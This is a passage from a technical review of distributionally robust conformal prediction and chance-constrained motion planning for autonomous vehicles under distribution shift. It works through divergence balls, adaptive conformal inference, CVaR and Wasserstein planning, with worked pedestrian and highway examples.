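The coverage of an ordinary 95% prediction set can therefore fall to 91.9% at radius 0.01. Guaranteeing 95% coverage requires solving g(β) = 0.95, which gives β ≈ 0.973, so the threshold must be about the 97.3% quantile instead of the 95% quantile. At the same radius, the required level is about 97.5% for a Kullback-Leibler ball and 96% for total variation.

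The new level depends only on the divergence, the radius and the target coverage, so it is the same for pedestrians and photographs and requires no model of how the inputs might change. By the data-processing inequality, if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes shifts by at most ρ, so does the distribution of scores, so it is enough to work with the scores. How much larger the prediction set becomes, in metres, does depend on the data. If the scores above the 95% quantile are few and spread out, the 97.3% quantile can be much larger.

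With finite data there is a small further loss. Let ρ* be the true divergence of the deployment scores from the nominal ones, and ρ the radius used to build the set. Cauchois and colleagues prove that the coverage is at least

$$g_{\rho^*}\!\left(\frac{\lceil n\,\beta\rceil}{n+1}\right), \qquad \text{where } g_\rho(\beta) = 1-\alpha.$$

For n = 1,000 and ρ = ρ* = 0.01, the threshold is the 973rd score and the coverage bound is 94.9%. Using the 974th score instead restores the full 95%. The theorem also applies when the chosen radius is too small. If engineers guard against a divergence of 0.01 but the true divergence is 0.04, the large-sample bound is 92.7%, so the guarantee weakens gradually.

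When Cauchois and colleagues repeated the tilting experiment with a radius of 0.01, average coverage rose above 95% on five datasets where the ordinary method had failed. The theorem doesn't explain this success, because the divergences they report for these datasets are all larger than the radius. Four are between 0.02 and 0.05, and the fifth is 3.65. Coverage probably held because a tilt along one direction reduces it less than the worst shift of the same size would.

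They also tried the method on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, where nobody had designed the shift. Ordinary conformal sets for a ResNet-50 classifier covered 88% on the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% on the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust sets covered more in every comparison and were not substantially larger, with a radius estimated from difficult regions of the original data. One can check what radius these shifts demand. A fall from 95% to 88% is possible only if the chi-squared divergence is at least

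$$\frac{(0.95-0.88)^2}{2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.05,$$

and the ImageNet figures give nearly the same value. Careful attempts to reproduce a dataset thus produced at least five times the divergence of 0.01 used in the tilting experiment. A radius of 0.05 calls for roughly the 98.7% quantile for 95% coverage.

In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2024) use the worst-case quantile to monitor a system while it runs. They write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "stay half a metre from the wall until the goal". The formula gives each complete trajectory a score that is positive when the trajectory meets the requirement. Partway through a run, the monitor predicts the rest of the trajectory, computes its score and subtracts the worst-case quantile of earlier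 prediction errors. If the result is positive, the run will meet the requirement with at least the stated probability. The guarantee assumes a known upper bound on the f-divergence between the distributions of trajectories at design time and in deployment.

### Raising the level and widening the threshold

Aolaritei and colleagues build prediction sets for the Lévy-Prokhorov ball instead. They prove that, for a ball with distance ε and fraction ρ, the largest (1 − α)-quantile of the scores is

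$$\text{Quantile}(1-\alpha+\rho) + \varepsilon,$$

where the quantile on the left is that of the nominal scores. Each parameter has its own effect. The fraction ρ raises the level, because the adversary can push that share of the scores above any threshold. The distance ε widens the threshold itself, because the adversary can also increase every score by ε. For 95% coverage with ρ = 0.02 and ε = 0.1 m, the pedestrian's disc gets the 97% quantile of the errors as its radius, plus 10 cm.

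In this formula, ε is a change in the score. If engineers state the shift as a distance in the data instead, they must first convert it to a shift in the scores, whose distribution is the pushforward of the data distribution through the scoring function. If that function has Lipschitz constant L, a ball with parameters ε and ρ in the data becomes at worst a ball with parameters Lε and ρ in the scores. The fraction ρ stays the same because each case that jumps in the data still has only one score.

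The experiments show that L is the difficult part for neural networks. Aolaritei and colleagues calibrated prediction sets for 90% coverage on clean images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet. They then added random noise of up to u to every pixel of the test images and replaced a fraction p of the labels with neighbouring ones, with u up to 1 and p up to 5%. Ordinary sets lost more coverage as u and p grew, while the Lévy-Prokhorov and chi-squared sets both kept at least 90%. The two kinds of robust set were similar in size on ImageNet, but the Lévy-Prokhorov sets were significantly smaller on MNIST.

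They set ρ = p, as the theory suggests, but used 2 in place of the Lipschitz constant because estimates of the true constant gave a very loose bound. They kept 2 because it gave valid coverage in the tests. The results therefore show that the form of the correction works well but don't certify coverage for noise of a given size.

The third dataset, iWildCam, contains photographs of animals taken by automatic cameras and sorted into 182 classes. The calibration images came from the same camera positions as the training data and the test images from new positions, so lighting, vegetation and the mix of species changed. Aolaritei and colleagues computed coverage over a grid of values for ε and ρ. Along the line where coverage was 90%, the smallest sets contained about seven classes. That is a best case that depends on choosing the ball well, because finding the line required labels from the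 new cameras, which an operator wouldn't have in advance.

### When the set contains everything

The level 1 − α + ρ can't exceed 100%. At 95% coverage with ρ = 0.05, it reaches 100%, so the threshold must be at least the largest score that the nominal distribution can produce. That score can't be determined from a finite sample, and for many distributions it is infinite. With ρ above 0.05, the adversary can send more than 5% of the cases arbitrarily far away, so no finite threshold gives 95% coverage. The only valid disc then covers the whole plane, and the only valid set of classes lists all of them. Such a set is called vacuous because its coverage guarantee holds but it rules out no outcomes.

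Real shifts easily reach this point. A ball large enough to include the earlier shift to night driving, which was 0.39 in total variation, gives finite thresholds only for coverage targets below 61%. If calibration data are scarce, the sets become vacuous even before the limit. With ρ = 0.04, the threshold must be at the 99% level, which requires at least 99 calibration cases. With ρ = 0.049, it requires at least 999.

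With a chi-squared ball, by contrast, some quantile below 100% is enough at any finite radius, because the worst-case distribution can't put probability on outcomes that had none before the shift. But the night-driving shift has a chi-squared divergence of about 7.7, and at that radius 95% coverage needs the 99.98% quantile. With 1,000 calibration cases, even using the largest score as the threshold guarantees only about 87.5% coverage. Reaching 95% takes about 6,200 cases, and the disc's radius would then be the largest prediction error among them.

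### Level, value and an unlucky calibration set

Part of any correction accounts for sampling error rather than shift. Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over possible calibration sets and new cases, so a particular calibration set can give lower coverage. To measure how often this happens, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, drew 1,000 calibration images from ImageNet a thousand times, with no shift and a target of 90%. Average coverage was 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the draws produced a threshold with at least 90% coverage, so an engineer who calibrated once before shipping would have had about a 45% chance of falling short of the target.

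The remedy is a guarantee with two levels: with high confidence over the calibration data, the coverage for new cases is at least the target. Long and colleagues compare two ways to obtain it. Conformal prediction raises the quantile level, for instance from 90% to 91%. Wasserstein optimisation puts a ball of order infinity around the observed scores, which leaves the level alone and adds the radius to the threshold. For small corrections the two are related by

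$$\text{extra threshold} \approx \frac{\text{extra level}}{f(q)},$$

where f(q) is the density of the scores at the target quantile q. Where scores are dense, a higher level hardly moves the threshold. In a sparse tail it can move the threshold a long way.

The two thresholds differ much more in what engineers can certify from data. An exact binomial calculation certifies the raised level for every distribution. At 95% confidence, a finite threshold needs at least 59 calibration cases for 95% coverage and 2,995 for 99.9% coverage, following the same 3/n rule as clean test records. The Wasserstein threshold is finite for any sample size, but the radius that Long and colleagues can certify depends on a lower bound for the density over the whole range of scores. Engineers seldom know that bound, so in practice they tune the radius and lose the guarantee.

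The ImageNet results favour conformal prediction. With the binomial correction, 90.4% of draws reached the target and the sets contained 2.0 classes on average, compared with 1.8 for the uncorrected method. A Wasserstein radius of 0.03 reached the target in 96.5% of draws. But in 6% of them, it pushed the threshold above 1, the highest possible score, so the set contained all 1,000 classes.

Long and colleagues then add shift to the two-level guarantee. For K calibration cases and a chance b of an unlucky calibration set, the Lévy-Prokhorov threshold becomes

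$$\text{Quantile}\!\left(1-\alpha+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/b)}{2K}}+\rho\right)+\varepsilon.$$

With K = 1,000 and b = 10%, the square root term, which corrects for sampling error, adds 3.4 percentage points to the level. This is more than the correction for shift at ρ = 0.02.

The experiments used ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet validation images with artificial corruptions at five severities. The ball's parameters, ε = 0.002 and ρ = 0.02, were chosen so that the single-level method of Aolaritei and colleagues would reach 90% average coverage at the mildest severity. For mild motion blur, that method averaged 90.7% coverage, but only 74.5% of calibration draws reached 90%. The two-level version reached 90% in every draw, but the median set size grew from 2.5 to 6.8 classes. Its coverage held at the two mildest severities and then deteriorated, as expected, since the ball was sized for the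 mildest one. Ordinary conformal sets fell to 50% coverage under the strongest Gaussian noise.

### Using unlabelled data from deployment

So far we have assumed the size of the shift. A deployed system collects many inputs from the new distribution, though usually without labels. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) uses these inputs to bound the loss of coverage and then reduce it.

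Let F_P and F_Q be the cumulative distribution functions of the nominal and the deployment scores. A threshold s covers F_P(s) before the shift and F_Q(s) after it. Correia and Louizos average the gap between the two over all coverage targets from 0 to 100%. With plenty of calibration data, a target chosen uniformly gives a threshold with the density f_P of the nominal scores, so the average gap is at most

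$$\int f_P(s)\,|F_P(s)-F_Q(s)|\,ds \;\le\; \big(\max f_P\big)\, W_1,$$

because in one dimension the Wasserstein distance W₁ is the area between the two curves.

Without labels F_Q is unknown, but a classifier scores every possible class, so the true class's score must be among them. The smallest and largest scores for each image therefore give two curves with F_Q between them, and these curves give a bound that needs no labels. Correia and Louizos search for weights on the calibration cases that minimize this bound, then take the threshold from the weighted scores. A second variant replaces the two extremes with the score of a class drawn from the model's probabilities and the score of a class drawn at random. F_Q isn't certain to lie between the resulting curves, but it usually did, and this variant mostly came closer to the target coverage on the harder data.

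The table gives coverage for a target of 90%, with the average number of classes per set in brackets. The learned weights are those of the second variant, fitted with 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled images from the new distribution. The last column shows the results we would have got with labelled data from the new distribution.

| Test images | No correction | Learned weights | With labels |
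|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 79.6% (24) | 88.2% (46) | 90.0% (52) |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 78.7% (2.7) | 94.8% (29) | 89.8% (11) |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 58.7% (3.3) | 93.5% (123) | 89.9% (80) |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 29.8% (3.3) | 84.0% (266) | 89.7% (339) |

The weights recover most of the lost coverage, which is impressive for a method that uses no new labels and needs no assumed radius. They don't guarantee 90% coverage, because the bound applies to an average over all targets, and shrinking it may not fix coverage on the one target that matters. Correia and Louizos also warn that the weights can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift, so one should first check that a shift has occurred.

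At severity 5, a valid 90% set needs 339 of 1,000 classes even with labels from the new distribution (last column). This affects every method in this family, because the classifier can no longer identify the images reliably and a better threshold can't fix that. Set sizes also depend heavily on the classifier and the test sample. On iWildCam, Correia and Louizos needed 52 classes for 90% coverage, while Aolaritei and colleagues needed seven. Both scores rank an image's classes in the same order, so the choice of score can't explain the difference.

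### Adaptive conformal inference

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a rival that needs neither a radius nor a model of the shift in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It adjusts the threshold while the system runs. At step t the method builds a conformal set with nominal miss rate α_t, observes the true outcome, and updates

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

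where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With a target miss rate α of 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0095, which enlarges the next set. A success raises it by 0.0005, so nineteen successes cancel one miss.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates over T steps and rearranging:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

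When α_t falls below zero, the prediction set contains every possible outcome, so it can't miss and α_t rises again. α_t therefore never drops below −γ. With α₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the average miss rate exceeds 5% by at most 0.06/(0.01 × T), or 0.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the misses may all come at the worst time. Suppose α_t has climbed to 0.5 during an easy summer, because small discs were enough. When conditions turn bad, the method can make about 50 more misses than the usual 5% rate would produce before α_t reaches zero. A robust set with an adequate radius keeps its coverage from the first encounter after the shift, whereas the adaptive method adjusts only after it has missed. The adaptive method also needs to observe the true outcomes. The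 car can usually see a pedestrian's position two seconds later, but an obstacle that the detector missed may never be recorded unless there is a collision.

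## How can a planner keep collision risk below a limit when its trajectory predictor meets new conditions?

Prediction discs already give a planner a simple safety rule, which is to keep out of every disc. The rule is stricter than necessary, because it bans the whole disc, including parts where pedestrians hardly ever go. A planner can instead limit the probability of a collision directly. Let u be a candidate path, Z the uncertain trajectory of a pedestrian, and A_u the set of trajectories that end in a collision with a car on path u. With an allowed risk of α, the chance constraint is P(Z ∈ A_u) ≤ α, and its distributionally robust version is

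$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} Q(Z \in A_u) \le \alpha.$$

For a fixed path, the left-hand side is the worst-case failure probability from before. The problem is harder here because the planner has to search over paths, and each path has its own collision set.

### f-divergences: a stricter risk limit

In an f-divergence ball, the worst-case collision probability depends on the path only through the path's nominal collision probability p, and it rises with p. The robust constraint is therefore an ordinary chance constraint with a smaller limit α′, the value of p at which the worst case reaches the original limit α. The adjustment is the same as for prediction sets. At ρ = 0.01, a 5% limit becomes 4% for total variation, about 2.7% for chi-squared and about 2.5% for Kullback-Leibler. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) credits the Kullback-Leibler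 result to Hu and Hong (2013).

A planner that already handles chance constraints needs only a stricter risk limit, so this kind of robustness requires no extra computation. But it does little when the planner works from samples. Suppose a predictor supplies 100 possible trajectories for a pedestrian. With a chi-squared or Kullback-Leibler ball, the stricter limit lets the path hit two of them instead of five. But the distributions in these two balls put no probability on trajectories outside the samples, so a path that misses all 100 by a centimetre counts as having no collision risk, whatever the ball's radius. Chen and colleagues note that Jiang and Guan address this by replacing the samples with a kernel density estimate, which spreads each sample over its surroundings so that a near miss counts as a small chance of collision.

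### The exact condition for Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball takes near misses into account without any smoothing. Let the ball of order 1 and radius ε surround N equally weighted samples, and let d₍₁₎(u) ≤ d₍₂₎(u) ≤ … be their distances to the collision set of path u, in increasing order. Chen and colleagues prove that the path satisfies the robust constraint exactly when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N} d_{(i)}(u) \;\ge\; N\varepsilon .$$

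The left-hand side divided by N is the amount of transport the greedy adversary described earlier needs to move the αN closest samples into the collision set. If that amount is at least ε, the adversary can't raise the collision probability above α.

With N = 100, α = 5% and ε = 0.02 m, the distances of the five closest samples must add up to at least 2 m, an average of 40 cm each. In the earlier example with 100 encounters, the three smallest gaps were 0.6, 1.2 and 1.5 m, which already add up to 3.3 m, so that path is acceptable at α = 5%. At α = 2%, only the two closest samples count. Their distances add up to 1.8 m, which is below 2 m, so the path fails. This agrees with its worst-case collision probability of 2.13%, which is above the 2% limit.

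Samples that the path hits have distance zero, so a path may hit one of the 100 samples if the next four distances add up to 2 m, or four if the fifth sample is 2 m away. The equivalence holds only for a positive radius. At ε = 0 every path satisfies the inequality, including one that hits all the samples, so setting the radius to zero in this formula removes the constraint rather than restoring the ordinary chance constraint.

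Dividing both sides by αN shows that the average distance over the closest fraction α of the samples must be at least ε/α. For a radius ε of 2 cm, that is 0.4 m at a risk limit of 5%, 2 m at 1% and 20 m at 0.1%. More samples don't reduce these clearances. Staying 20 m from the nearest plausible pedestrian is impossible on most streets, so a ball of order 1 is impractical with a strict risk limit, even at this small radius. With a ball of order 2, the same argument requires a root-mean-square distance of at least ε/√α, which is only 0.63 m at 0.1%. However, the planner must then assume that large deviations are much rarer.

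### Searching for a path

Checking the condition for one path takes a sort and a sum. Choosing the best path is harder because the closest samples change from path to path. Chen and colleagues avoid listing all the combinations by writing the sum of the smallest distances as a maximisation over one threshold t:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N} d_{(i)} \;=\; \max_t \Big\{ \alpha N\, t - \sum_{i=1}^{N} (t-d_i)_+ \Big\}.$$

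If the five closest distances are 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 m, the best threshold is t = 0.5 m. The shortfalls below it add up to 0.5 m, and 5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 m, which just satisfies the example constraint. An optimiser can choose t and the shortfalls together with the path.

The remaining difficulty is that the distances make the problem non-convex, so an optimiser can get stuck at a path that is only locally best. Suppose the planner has decided to pass a pedestrian on the left, so that "safe" means the pedestrian stays on the right of a straight line. The distance to a collision then changes linearly with the path until the line reaches the sample, and stays at zero beyond that. This kink causes the non-convexity. Chen and colleagues add one yes-or-no variable per sample, which records whether the path is allowed to be unsafe for that sample, in which case its distance counts as zero.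 This gives a mixed-integer program that commercial solvers can handle. The exact form covers a single linear safety condition, or several if the uncertainty shifts their boundaries without tilting them. An ordinary chance constraint on the same N samples also needs N yes-or-no variables, and for a single condition, robustness adds only N + 1 continuous variables and N constraints.

Their timing tests used a freight problem in which five factories supply distribution centres whose demand is uncertain, and the allowed risk was 10%. The table shows median solution times with 50 centres. The larger radii are nine values spaced evenly up to the point where no plan is feasible.

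| Samples | Ordinary chance constraint | Robust, smallest radius | Robust, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 s | 167 s | 0.2–0.3 s |
| 100 | 1,293 s | over an hour | 5–20 s |
| 150 | over an hour | over an hour | 189–325 s |

Surprisingly, the robust problem was much faster to solve than the ordinary one at every radius except the smallest. With a larger radius, there are fewer combinations of samples for which a plan may violate the constraints, so the set of feasible plans is closer to convex. Solution times still grow steeply with the number of samples, and even on today's computers, a car that replans several times a second could hardly solve the exact problem for 150 samples.

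In a second test, Chen and colleagues stopped the solver after two minutes and checked the plans on fresh data. With fewer than 800 samples, the ordinary plans far exceeded the 10% risk limit. The robust plans stayed close to it and typically cost less than 2% more. The test shows protection against sampling error but not against distribution shift, because the fresh data came from the same distribution as the samples and they had chosen the radius by cross-validation on those samples.

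### The CVaR approximation

Most robot planners replace the exact constraint with one on the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. For a car and a pedestrian, the loss can be their overlap in metres, with clearance counted as negative overlap. If more than 5% of cases were collisions, the worst 5% would all have positive overlap, so their average would be positive too. Requiring the CVaR to be at most zero therefore guarantees a collision probability of at most 5%. With linear safety conditions, this constraint is convex and needs no yes-or-no variables.

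For a single linear condition and a Wasserstein ball, Chen and colleagues show that the CVaR constraint is the same as the exact condition, except that a sample the path hits counts as minus the depth of the overlap instead of zero. Suppose the path overlaps one sample by 1 m and the next four are 0.6 m away. The path passes the exact condition with a sum of 2.4 m but fails the CVaR constraint, where the sum is 1.4 m. The CVaR constraint in effect gives the adversary an extra 1 m of budget for a sample that is already in collision.

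The exact constraint and the CVaR constraint give the same answer when the best path under the exact constraint hits no samples, which is always the case if α is at most 1/N. A planner with 100 samples therefore loses nothing by using CVaR if its risk limit is 1% or lower, as it is in many safety applications.

At higher limits the loss can be total. Adapting an example by Chen and colleagues, suppose a pedestrian steps 1 m into the road with probability 4% and otherwise stays on the kerb, and the road is so narrow that the car can pass at most 0.5 m from the kerb. The collision risk is 4%, so with plenty of data and a small radius the exact constraint at 5% accepts the path. In the worst 5% of cases, the average clearance is

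$$\frac{0.04 \times (-0.5) + 0.01 \times 0.5}{0.05} = -0.3 \text{ m},$$

so the CVaR constraint rejects every path. One may feel that it is right to do so. Hakobyan and Yang (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Risk Map for Learning-Based Motion Planning and Control*, prefer CVaR for its own sake because it reflects how bad the rare cases are, whereas a chance constraint only counts them. That is a good argument when the loss measures harm. Metres of overlap measure it poorly, since a glancing blow at high speed can be worse than a full one at walking pace.

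### Splitting the risk between conditions

A safe path has to satisfy a condition for each pedestrian at each moment. The Bonferroni approximation divides the allowed risk, α, among these conditions and constrains each one separately. The total risk then can't exceed α, because the probability that at least one condition fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities.

Dividing the allowance among the conditions wastes most of it when they fail together. Suppose a pedestrian steps out with probability 3% and then blocks the path of both the front and the rear of the car. The collision risk is 3%, but the two separate risks add up to 6%, so no division of a 5% allowance works. Chen and colleagues use a similar case to show that Bonferroni can reject every plan while CVaR finds the best one. In a variant of the kerb example the reverse happens, so neither approximation is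 always better.

Splitting the risk limit across time steps is especially conservative for planners, since a pedestrian who steps out is usually in the way for many steps in a row. Take a horizon of 20 steps, a total risk limit of 5% and a radius of 0.02 m, where the distance between two trajectories is their largest gap at any step. The joint constraint requires an average clearance of 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 m over the closest 5% of trajectories. An equal split allows each step a risk of 0.25%, which raises the required average clearance to 0.02/0.0025 = 8 m over the closest 0.25%.

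### A risk map around Gaussian-process predictions

Hakobyan and Yang apply the CVaR constraint to a robot car driving among vehicles whose intentions it must learn. The predictor uses Gaussian-process regression, which fits a function to examples and attaches a Gaussian uncertainty to each prediction. The robot observes how another vehicle has steered and accelerated, predicts what that vehicle will do next, and obtains a mean and a covariance for the vehicle's position at each future step. These predictions are poor when the vehicle abruptly changes direction, so the planner surrounds each predicted Gaussian with a Wasserstein ball of order 2.

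The risk map gives each robot position its worst-case CVaR over this ball. The loss is r² minus the squared distance between the two vehicles, where r is the safe distance. In the driving tests, r was 2.1 m, including a 10 cm margin, and the CVaR covered the worst 5% of cases. With the chosen tolerance, the average squared distance in those cases had to be at least about (2.05 m)².

Hakobyan and Yang use a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknowns include matrices, to derive an upper bound on the map, because computing it exactly would mean searching over all distributions in the ball. The planner, a variant of the algorithm RRT*, grows a tree of random feasible motions from the robot's position and keeps a branch only if the bound is low enough at each step. It must solve one semidefinite program per obstacle for every node of the tree. For a controller that has to optimise its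 inputs continuously, Hakobyan and Yang train a neural network to imitate the solutions. On random test cases, the network classified unsafe positions as safe at rates between 0.08% and 0.4%, depending on the radius. These rates are low, but a controller that relies on the network no longer has a strict upper bound on the risk.

The experiments simulated a highway scenario with two other vehicles 1,000 times for each radius tested, adding random noise to the predicted positions.

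| Radius (m) | Cost of the route | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3,223 | 5.2% |
| 0.01 | 3,224 | 3.4% |
| 0.05 | 3,303 | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 3,796 | 2.4% |

Increasing the radius from 0 to 1 cm removes about a third of the collisions and barely raises the route cost. Increasing it from 5 to 10 cm raises the route cost by 15%, and the drop in collisions from 2.8% to 2.4% is within the random variation of 1,000 runs. The collision rates are probably too high in absolute terms, because they include every run in which any planned position, up to ten steps ahead, came within 2.1 m of another vehicle, even if the robot changed its plan before getting there.

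These tests provide little evidence about new conditions, because the added noise had a standard deviation of only about 3 cm in each direction. The radii are also small compared with the errors that matter. The order-2 distance between two Gaussians with the same covariance is the distance between their means, so a radius of 0.1 m covers a prediction that is 10 cm off. If the predictor gives a car probability 1 of staying in its lane, a distribution within this radius can put the car 3.5 m away, in the next lane, with probability at most (0.1/3.5)², or 0.08%. Yet the error in the highway scenario is a wrongly predicted lane change.

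A second scenario appears to contradict this. At an intersection, another vehicle suddenly turned left when the predictor had forecast a right turn. Neither standard RRT*, which relies on the mean prediction, nor CC-RRT*, which uses a chance constraint on the predicted distribution, found a feasible path. The robust planner avoided the collision at every radius tested, including 0.0001 m. But a ball of that radius lets the mean move by only a tenth of a millimetre, which is too little to protect the robot from a wrongly predicted turn. The protection more likely came from the semidefinite bound, which uses only the mean and covariance and so covers every distribution that shares them. For a loss that is linear in position, the worst-case CVaR at 5% is then 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, whereas a Gaussian chance constraint requires a margin of 1.6. The wider margin helped here, but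 it comes from the approximation and would remain at a radius of zero.

### Calibration data made for the current conditions

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that a planner can often observe some feature of the new conditions, such as traffic density or visibility, which they call a nuisance parameter. If a model can learn how prediction errors depend on this parameter, the planner can recalibrate for the conditions it finds and needs a ball of distributions only to cover the remaining mismatch.

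The method takes a trained trajectory predictor and collects its errors in several environments. A diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, learns to generate these errors for a given value of the parameter. While driving, the robot measures the parameter over a short interval and generates several hundred synthetic errors for that value. It combines the errors for all obstacles and time steps into one nonconformity score, the largest error after scaling, so one threshold covers the whole run and the planner doesn't have to divide the allowed risk between steps. The planner takes the usual conformal quantile of the synthetic scores and adds a correction for the radius. It then plans a path that stays clear of the resulting regions and replans at each step.

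Rahaman and colleagues prove that the robot avoids collisions throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ if the real scores lie within the chosen radius of the synthetic ones and the planner finds a feasible path at every step. Larger regions make the second condition harder to meet because they are more likely to block every path, and the theorem includes no fallback for that case.

The radius can be set in two ways. One is to estimate the distance between real and synthetic scores from a few recorded runs in the new environment or, if there are none, in the most similar known environments. The other is to use a theoretical bound on the diffusion model's error. This bound limits the Wasserstein distance of order 2, but the planner in the tests corrects for a ball of order infinity, and a small distance of order 2 doesn't imply a small one of order infinity. The bound also applies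 to the error for a single obstacle at a single step, and errors that are realistic individually may still combine into an unrealistic maximum. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the theoretical radius, and the accuracy of the estimated radius depends on the quality of the recorded runs.

The planner was tested in ORCA, a simulator in which agents adjust their velocities to avoid each other. The robot drove along a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, one approaching in its own lane. In the original calibration data, both obstacles stayed in their lanes. In the ten test environments, they moved slightly faster and drifted between 44% and 74% of the way towards the other lane, going a little farther in each successive environment. The observable was the obstacles' average sideways speed, so the experiment does not show whether traffic density or visibility would work as well.

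The diffusion model learned from five of the ten environments, and the other five were new to it. Synthetic errors resembled the real ones most closely when the model received the matching sideways speed. Four planners then aimed for 90% coverage:

- The first, an earlier method by Lindemann and colleagues, used the fixed original calibration set. When it planned once at the start and never corrected itself, it had frequent safety violations.
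- A planner with synthetic errors but no correction for a radius also had some violations.
- The two planners with synthetic errors and a radius, one estimated and one theoretical, kept near-perfect safety and at least the target coverage in all ten environments.

Replanning at each step made collisions rarer, even for the planners whose prediction regions had lost coverage. The robot can swerve when an obstacle leaves its region, so feedback prevents some of the collisions that calibration is supposed to prevent. A low collision rate in closed loop is therefore weak evidence that the prediction regions are valid.

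The comparison with the planner that used a fixed calibration set is also less informative than it looks, because that planner didn't correct for shift. Zhao and colleagues had already shown how to enlarge regions from a fixed calibration set, and a fixed set with a large enough radius would presumably have been safe too. Rahaman and colleagues argue that such regions would be too large to plan around. This is plausible, given how far the obstacles drifted, but none of their four planners tests it. Four of the five new environments also lay between environments that the model had seen, so the results support interpolation but hardly test extrapolation.

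The planner alone took about 42 ms of computation per step. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples, the total stayed below half a second. That is within the one-second limit Rahaman and colleagues set, but it can be several times the simulator's 125 ms step.

### Other drivers respond to the plan

In both planners, the predictions of how others will move do not depend on the path the planner is about to choose. In traffic, a driver may brake if the robot merges early and accelerate if it waits. Rahaman and colleagues leave such reactions to future work.

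One ball around one prediction would have to be large enough to contain the reactions to every path under consideration. Making a new prediction for each candidate path, so that the centre of the ball depends on u, would allow a smaller ball. The condition on the closest samples still works for any single path, because the planner can draw samples for that path and add up the distances. The mixed-integer program doesn't carry over, because it requires the samples to stay fixed while the solver changes the path. A tree planner that scores one candidate at a time could handle plan-dependent predictions more easily, but it would have to run the predictor for every branch.

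### The radius must also cover the predictor's errors

Chen and colleagues put their ball around observed data. A planner with a learned predictor usually puts it around the predictor's output, and the radius then has to cover more. Let $\hat P$ be the distribution that the network predicts for a scene, $\hat P_N$ the N samples drawn from it, and Q the true distribution of what the pedestrian will do. By the triangle inequality,

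$$W_1(Q, \hat P_N) \;\le\; W_1(Q, \hat P) + W_1(\hat P, \hat P_N).$$

Drawing more samples from the network shrinks only the last term. The term $W_1(Q, \hat P)$ is the network's own error, which exists even in familiar conditions and can grow in new ones.

Suppose that in the city where the predictor was trained, 2% of pedestrians at a certain kind of kerb step 3 m into the road and the rest stay where they are. The predictor therefore returns 98 samples on the kerb and two in the road. A candidate path passes 0.7 m from the kerb and would hit anyone who steps out. The five smallest distances are 0, 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 m, which add up to 2.1 m, so at a radius of 0.02 m the path meets the robust 5% limit. In another city, 20% of pedestrians step out, but the predictor has no information about this difference and still places only two samples in a hundred in the road. If neither the car nor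 the pedestrian reacts, the car hits 20% of pedestrians, despite a robust guarantee of at most 5%.

The ball was too small for the guarantee to hold, because the true distribution differs from the predicted one by 0.54 m (18% of the probability moved over 3 m). A radius of 0.54 m would make the guarantee true, but the five closest distances would then have to add up to 54 m, an average of almost 11 m, so on an ordinary street the car could only wait. Both choices of radius follow the theory correctly, but neither lets the car drive with a true guarantee.

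Centering the ball on measured errors, as Rahaman and colleagues do, eases the problem. If the predictor is often wrong by 3 m in conditions like the current ones, the calibration scores include 3 m errors, and the radius has to cover only the difference between generated and real errors. This works as long as the shift is detectable from the observable. If the two cities have the same traffic density and average walking speed, a model conditioned on those quantities generates the first city's errors in the second.

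Engineers can't measure the error in a predicted probability for a single scene, because each scene happens once and has one outcome. They can only compare predictions with outcomes over many scenes, where overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. Suppose a predictor gives every pedestrian a 10% chance of stepping into the road, but the true chance is 19% near schools and 1% elsewhere. If half the test scenes are near schools, 10% of pedestrians step out overall, and the predictor looks perfectly calibrated.

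## What happens to the ambiguity set as it passes through perception, planning and control?

The planners described so far use a radius in metres, which bounds the distance between distributions of pedestrian positions. Many shifts start earlier, in the camera images, and reach the planner only through the perception module. If images follow a distribution P, the outputs of a module f follow the pushforward of P, written f#P. An engineer who has a radius for the images needs to know how far apart the pushforwards can be, first after perception and then after planning and control.

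The data-processing inequality implies that no module can increase the radius of an ambiguity set defined by total variation or any other f-divergence. A Wasserstein radius can grow, however, because a module can move points farther apart.

### From ε to Lε

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L and a transport plan γ turns P into Q with an average move of at most ε. Wherever γ moves mass from ẑ to z, move the same mass from f(ẑ) to f(z). This is a transport plan between the pushforwards, so

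$$W_1(f\#Q, f\#P) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[d(f(z), f(\hat z))\big] \;\le\; L\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[d(z,\hat z)\big] \;\le\; L\varepsilon.$$

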